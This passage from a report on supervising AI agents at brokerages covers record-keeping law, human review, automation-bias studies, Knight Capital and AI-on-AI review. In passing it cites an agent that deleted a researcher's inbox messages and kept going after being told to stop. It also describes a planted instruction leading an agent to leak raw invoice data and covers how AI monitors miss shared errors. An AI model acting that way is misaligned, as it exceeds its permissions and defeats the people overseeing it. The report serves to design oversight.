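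Firms' estimates for ordinary messages also suggest that the price of storage is a poor guide to the total cost of keeping records. According to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Overhaul Communications Retention Rules*, firms estimated that keeping only communications involving registered staff would cut volumes by 15% to 45% and save the largest firms up to $5.5 million a year. The figures are rough. They come from surveys that SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) calls small and informal, and SIFMA was using them to argue for lighter rules.

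### Privacy and lawsuits

Privacy is a more serious objection to logging than cost. Even if the 80-adviser firm narrows each agent's permissions, a central log of all 80 agents will gradually collect details from all 12,000 client files. A thief who got into the log could learn nearly as much as from the client database. Regulation S-P also protects customer information in logs, so a breach could require the firm to send 12,000 notices.

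The firm can reduce the risk by replacing names and account numbers in the log with codes and keeping the key in a separate system that few people can open. Rule 204-2 expressly allows advisers to identify clients by code. Removing the details entirely would protect clients better, but then nobody could tell whose account a mistaken transfer came from.

Firms also object that logs create liability. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. If the log shows that the agent flagged an unfamiliar email address at 10:02 and the firm paid anyway, the client's lawyer will use it. Discovery can also cover millions of records. In 2025 a federal court hearing news publishers' copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million of them, with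 identifying details removed.

These drawbacks are real, but a firm without a log still has to answer the client. Her account statement shows that $15,000 is missing, and the firm would have no evidence that a principal phoned her first. A log can also clear the firm if a customer complains about a sale that she requested and has forgotten. After a data theft, the firm may not have to notify clients if the log shows that the agent never opened their files.

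The objection is stronger for material that no rule requires a firm to keep, such as an agent's written reasoning on routine tasks. A firm could reasonably delete that reasoning after 18 months and keep the action log for six years. It should set that schedule in advance and follow it consistently. Once a firm expects a lawsuit, it generally has to stop deleting anything relevant, and if it first decides to delete logs the week after a complaint, it will appear to be hiding something.

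### The text-message cases

The SEC can punish a firm for missing records even if no customer lost money. Between 2021 and 2025 it repeatedly punished firms that had not preserved "off-channel" messages, which employees sent about business on personal phones and apps such as WhatsApp. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. In September 2022 another 16 firms agreed to pay a total of more than $1.1 billion. Those settlements alone reach the figure Sidley gives for all SEC and FINRA cases from 2022 onwards, so the real total must be higher. In January 2025 another 12 firms agreed to pay about $63 million.

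A written policy was not enough to protect these firms. JPMorgan's brokerage prohibited business messages on personal apps, but employees, including managers who were supposed to enforce the policy, sent them anyway. The SEC did not need to show that any particular message was improper. SIFMA argued in its 2025 proposal that the rules might amount to strict liability, under which a firm is responsible even if it took reasonable care. Voluntarily reporting the problem did help Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that the SEC charged in September 2024 without imposing a penalty.

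An AI agent could easily cause the same kind of failure. If it confirms address changes by text message through a service that the firm's archive doesn't cover, the firm could fail to keep hundreds of customer communications a day. A representative who pastes a client's question into a chatbot on her own phone, then texts the client the answer, creates the same gap. Either way, the firm is missing messages to customers, which Rule 17a-4 plainly covers. The text-message cases would give much less support for penalising a firm that had kept every message, order and payment record but not its agent's written reasoning.

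A similar campaign also seems unlikely under the SEC's present leaders, who have criticised their predecessors' record-keeping cases. Proskauer's *SEC 2026 agenda key takeaways for investment advisers and investment companies* says those cases rested on an expansive interpretation of which records the adviser rule covers. K&L Gates expects the SEC to define which electronic communications advisers must keep, instead of settling this through enforcement. But a firm that stops logging its agents now would be taking a considerable risk. A narrower rule on communications might remove the duty to keep some prompts and drafts, but the firm would still need to record orders and payments and to show that it supervised the agent that made them.

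## Human review: where to place it and what it catches

FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, and law firms recommend human review for much of what AI produces. This advice depends on reviewers noticing mistakes. A firm's log can show that a principal approved a $15,000 transfer at 10:41, but not whether she would have noticed if a thief had written the client's email. Experiments show that people who check AI often miss its mistakes, and the same research suggests some ways to help them catch more.

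### Four kinds of review

People can approve an agent's action before it takes effect, monitor the agent while it works, check a sample of its finished work, or stop the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms for some of these roles. A person is "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. FINRA uses "human-in-the-loop" more loosely, to include regular checks for errors.

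Approval can prevent an error completely, but it is slow. Monitoring lets the agent work at full speed, but it is effective only if someone can notice a problem and react in time. Sampling takes little effort and is good at finding repeated faults, but it comes too late for a client whose money is already gone. Stopping an agent limits how long a fault lasts once someone has found it.

The right choice depends on how much harm an error would do and whether the firm could undo it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that uses these two tests. It blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. A brokerage or adviser might sort its work like this:

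| Task | What an error could do | Can the firm undo it? | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes of a client meeting | Reverse something the client said | Yes, while the adviser remembers the meeting | The adviser reads each note the same day |
| Answering questions about fees | Mislead a client about what she pays | Mostly, with a correction and a refund | Check every answer at first, then a sample |
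| Closing alerts about suspicious trades | Let insider dealing go unnoticed | Yes, but only if someone looks again | A sample of closed alerts, weighted towards large trades |
| Rebalancing a portfolio | Create a tax bill | Only by compensating the client | Approval of the plan before the first trade |
| Sending money to a new bank account | Pay a thief | Rarely | Approval of every payment, with a call to the client |
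| Executing trades at high speed | Lose millions within minutes | No | Automatic limits, monitoring and a quick way to stop |

A firm has to look for wrongly closed surveillance alerts itself, because nobody will complain about them the way customers complain about missing money. These errors are easy to underestimate because the firm can reopen an alert with a click once it finds the mistake.

A person can sometimes approve a whole plan instead of each step, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. An adviser with 150 clients could approve 150 rebalancing plans instead of perhaps 1,200 trades. However, the plan has to include the facts that matter. "Reduce shares from 70% to 60%" looks fine, but most advisers would stop and think if the plan said "sell $50,000 of shares in the taxable account, for a tax bill of about $6,000".

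### Why a check at the end can come too late

Small error rates add up over long tasks. At 99% reliability per step, an agent would complete 20 independent steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Suppose an advisory firm's agent opens accounts for 500 new clients a year, in 20 steps that run from reading the application form to buying the first investments and sending a welcome letter. It would make at least one mistake for about 91 of those clients. To reduce that to five, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

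Suppose the agent misreads a form at step 4 and records a cautious client as willing to take large risks. It chooses a portfolio of shares at step 9 and buys them at step 15. By the time someone checks the file after step 20, the shares may have fallen 8%, a loss of $16,000 on a $200,000 account. If someone had checked after step 14, the firm would only have had to correct one field and choose the portfolio again.

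The late check is also harder, because by then the portfolio, the trades and the welcome letter all match the wrong risk profile. To find the error, a reviewer has to compare them with the application form, not just with each other.

A firm should therefore place its main check just before the first step it can't easily undo. That check can't catch mistakes made in the last six steps. Those mistakes would still affect about 6% of clients, so the firm also needs to review a sample of finished files.

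An action can also look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can see the problem only if the approval screen shows how the agent made the file.

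### How large a sample needs to be

If a share *p* of an agent's outputs are wrong, a random sample of *n* outputs misses every error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This gives the following results:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Chance that a sample of 100 misses every error | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

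If a firm checks 100 of its agent's emails and finds no errors, the agent's error rate is probably not high, but the firm can't conclude that it is below 1%.

A six-person brokerage whose agent writes 40 emails a week would need more than seven weeks to collect 299 of them and almost a year and a half to collect 2,995. By then, the vendor may have changed the model, and the earlier results may no longer apply. But the firm can check all 40 emails in two hours a week, at three minutes each. For a small firm, sampling makes more sense for meeting notes than for anything that involves money.

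A large firm whose agents complete 10,000 tasks a day can check 299 of them in about ten hours of staff time, at two minutes each. At a 1% error rate, the agents make about 100 mistakes a day, and reviewers will find around three of them in the sample. Staff then need more time to work out what caused those three and search the logs for the rest.

The figures also hold only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If she notices only 60% of them, she needs to review 498 outputs instead of 299 for the same 95% chance. Random sampling makes no use of what the firm already knows about risk. Rule 3110 allows risk-based review, so a brokerage might check every payment to a new bank account and sample the rest.

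### What experiments on reviewers have found

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It persists with new AI tools, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), although its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually spent about eight seconds on each decision and let through 40% of the seven. Most of them allowed a fairly harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, but about a third let the agent read recent bank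 transactions.

The 40% figure probably overstates the risk at a brokerage. The participants played the agent's user, who may be glad of an extra service she didn't ask for, while a principal has to compare a payment with a client's instruction. Still, a busy principal might also spend about eight seconds on a payment that looks routine.

In the experiment most like a brokerage's paperwork, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A clerk might similarly catch a wrong digit in an account number but miss a withdrawal that breaks the rules for retirement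 accounts. Reviewers need to know the subject, and paying them more may not help, since a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no meaningful effect.

AI advice can also influence people's financial decisions even when it ignores their circumstances. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among 11 products. Each then received one of two fixed AI recommendations at random, either aggressive or conservative. 81% changed their portfolios, and about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final choices. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference. Professional advisers may be harder to sway than these savers, but an adviser who reads an agent's proposed portfolio before forming her own view could be influenced in the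 same way.

A principal's 200 approvals in a row are a poor reason to remove the approval step. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file incidents involving agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt gave them too little information.

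### What makes reviewers better

Some studies suggest that experts are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. The evidence of bias was much weaker in other studies that gave experts realistic tasks. Several of the studies that found bias used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly.

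This is encouraging for a firm whose reviewers know the business and could lose their licences. But a principal with 300 approvals to finish before the market closes has much the same incentive to hurry as an online worker. The firm can control that incentive by limiting how many approvals it gives her.

Better information also helps. Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers, who each made 12 approval decisions, half of them on requests that violated the user's instructions. The share of bad requests they approved depended on what they saw:

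| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

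Reviewers clearly made better decisions when they had more information, though the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. A brokerage could apply this immediately by replacing "Approve transfer of $15,000?" with "This sends $15,000 to a bank account the client has never used, two minutes after a change of address, based on one email." Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the bad requests.

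A firm can also ask the reviewer to decide before she sees the agent's answer. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that this reduces over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point participants and members of the public made their own identification before receiving AI advice. One group switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. A principal could likewise judge whether the client's email is genuine before the software displays the agent's conclusion. This takes longer, so a firm would probably reserve it for large or unusual payments.

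The choice of reviewer and the effort needed to make a correction also affect what review catches. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures, and that people made fewer corrections when they had to enter the right number themselves. If rejecting an agent's payment requires a two-page form and approving it takes one click, a firm should expect reviewers to approve too many payments.

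### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Some systems act too fast for even an excellent reviewer to stop their errors. Knight Capital had people watching its positions on 1 August 2012, when faulty software cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains why those people could not prevent the loss.

In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had later moved the code that counted completed trades, without retesting Power Peg, so the function no longer stopped when it had filled an order. On 1 August, 212 customer orders activated it. The server kept sending new orders for each of them, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

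Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent employees 97 emails that identified the router and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not review them, and nobody acted on them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring tool issued no automatic alerts, so it relied entirely on people to notice a problem. It also did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the large ones had come from.

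The firm had no procedures for responding to such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the cause while the orders continued. In one attempted fix, it removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The eventual loss was about $10 million per minute the system ran.

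Human review could have prevented the disaster only if it had happened earlier. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. Knight had also had a warning from a smaller incident in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not broadly consider whether its controls against erroneous orders were adequate.

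Knight's software was conventional, and most agents at brokerages work far more slowly. But an agent with access to a firm's email system could quote the wrong fee to 12,000 clients within minutes. The cause of that error might also be harder to find than the cause of Knight's, because an agent can make the same mistake in many different ways.

### Who can stop an agent

Almazora reports that FINRA now suggests making clear who has the authority to shut down an agent. A firm should decide this in advance, because people naturally want to understand a fault during an incident before they switch anything off. At Knight's loss rate of $10 million a minute, a ten-minute discussion would cost $100 million.

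A short written rule could let any employee on duty stop the agent but allow only a principal to restart it. The rule should also name some triggers for stopping it, such as 20 address changes in ten minutes or payments from three clients to the same new bank account. Employees need to know that nobody will blame them for a false alarm. Stopping a paperwork agent unnecessarily might mean an afternoon of manual work, which is usually much less harmful than stopping it an hour late.

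A brokerage needs a way to stop an agent that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Yan mentions a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. To stop an agent, a brokerage should therefore disable its login and separately cancel any orders or payments already under way. The firm should also practise this on a quiet day and time it, since a stop that requires a call to the vendor's help desk may take hours.

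A six-person firm has nobody on duty at 2 a.m. It could add automatic triggers that disable the login, or let the agent act only during office hours. Limiting the hours is simpler, and few of the firm's clients will mind waiting until morning for an address change.

### Using AI to review AI

The best argument for AI reviewers is the volume of work. Checking 10,000 tasks a day by hand would take about 42 employees, more than most firms could spare. An AI reviewer could check all 10,000, the last as carefully as the first, and pass a few hundred to people.

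Yan tested a version of this with another 44 participants. A model screened the same 18 actions in advance, allowing eight and flagging ten, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. The participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. A brokerage could require a written reason before anyone releases a flagged action, at least for payments.

Seven scripted actions are a small test, however. In a separate evaluation, Yan had a model classify software tools by what they could do and simulated rules that blocked certain types of action. Because of the model's mistakes, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, its action labels varied for five of them.

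The most serious objection is that the agent and the AI reviewer may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 1% of 10,000 daily tasks wrong and the reviewer misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, about ten errors a day get through. But if half of the agent's errors come from something the reviewer shares, such as outdated training data on tax rules, the reviewer will miss all of those and one in ten of the others, for a total of 55. An instruction planted in a client's email could also mislead both systems if both read the email.

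A firm can reduce this overlap by using a model from another developer and giving the reviewer different evidence, such as the payment system's record instead of the agent's summary. Ordinary software should do whatever checks it can. For example, a program that compares two account numbers needs no AI, and planted instructions can't manipulate it.

Having people check an AI's work with help from the same AI is less promising. In one of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants used online research to check long answers from a GPT-4 model, and some also got guidance from that model on how to check them. The researchers concluded that it is hard to meaningfully help reviewers who know the AI is usually right.

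An AI reviewer also becomes part of the firm's supervisory system, so FINRA's suggestions about the reliability of AI used in supervision apply to it, and the firm now has two AI systems to supervise. The firm doesn't have to keep adding reviewers to check each other, because the AI reviewer has a narrower job than the agent and the firm can test it on, say, 500 old cases with known correct answers.

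People should also sample the work that the AI reviewer passed, because that is where the missed errors are. A better reviewer leaves fewer errors, so finding one takes a larger sample. If the reviewer reduces the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, a person must check 2,995 items instead of 299 for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

### Evidence that the review was real

The law firm Cooley advises that a person should review every AI-assisted output before it goes to a client. It distinguishes reviewing an output from reading it, and says a firm's policy should describe what the review involves. A ticked box labelled "reviewed" proves very little, so for a payment the policy might require the principal to compare the bank account with earlier payments, call the phone number on file and note who answered. An examiner can check those things later.

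A reviewer's rejection rate is hard to interpret on its own. A principal who approved 2,000 payments and rejected none may have had an excellent agent, or she may not have checked the payments. The firm can learn more by comparing her decisions with problems that emerged later. If clients reported eight wrong payments among the 2,000, she missed all eight. A firm should not set a target for rejections, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good work.

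Review time is useful as evidence of how carefully someone reviewed mainly when it is very short. A principal who approves 400 payments in 20 minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each and cannot have phoned anyone. Longer times are weaker evidence of careful review. Beck and colleagues found that people spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether or not they judged it correctly. People who spent more time on the whole task did somewhat better, after the researchers accounted for other differences.

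Seeded errors, which the firm plants on purpose, give the most direct evidence of how many errors a reviewer catches. Suppose a firm plants 20 in a month's work and the principal catches 16, or 80%. If she also found 12 real errors that month, there were probably about 15, and about three got through. With only 20 seeds, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, so the firm should combine several months of results before drawing strong conclusions. The seeds also have to be as hard to spot as real errors, because almost any reviewer would catch obvious typing mistakes.

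The firm must make sure that a seeded payment is never sent, even if the principal approves it. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) suggests mock audits, which would cover human monitoring of AI outputs, and the firm could include these tests in them. If the principal catches only eight of the 20, the firm has a record of a known weakness, as Two Sigma did. It should then reduce her workload, improve her screen or take payments away from the agent until the results improve.
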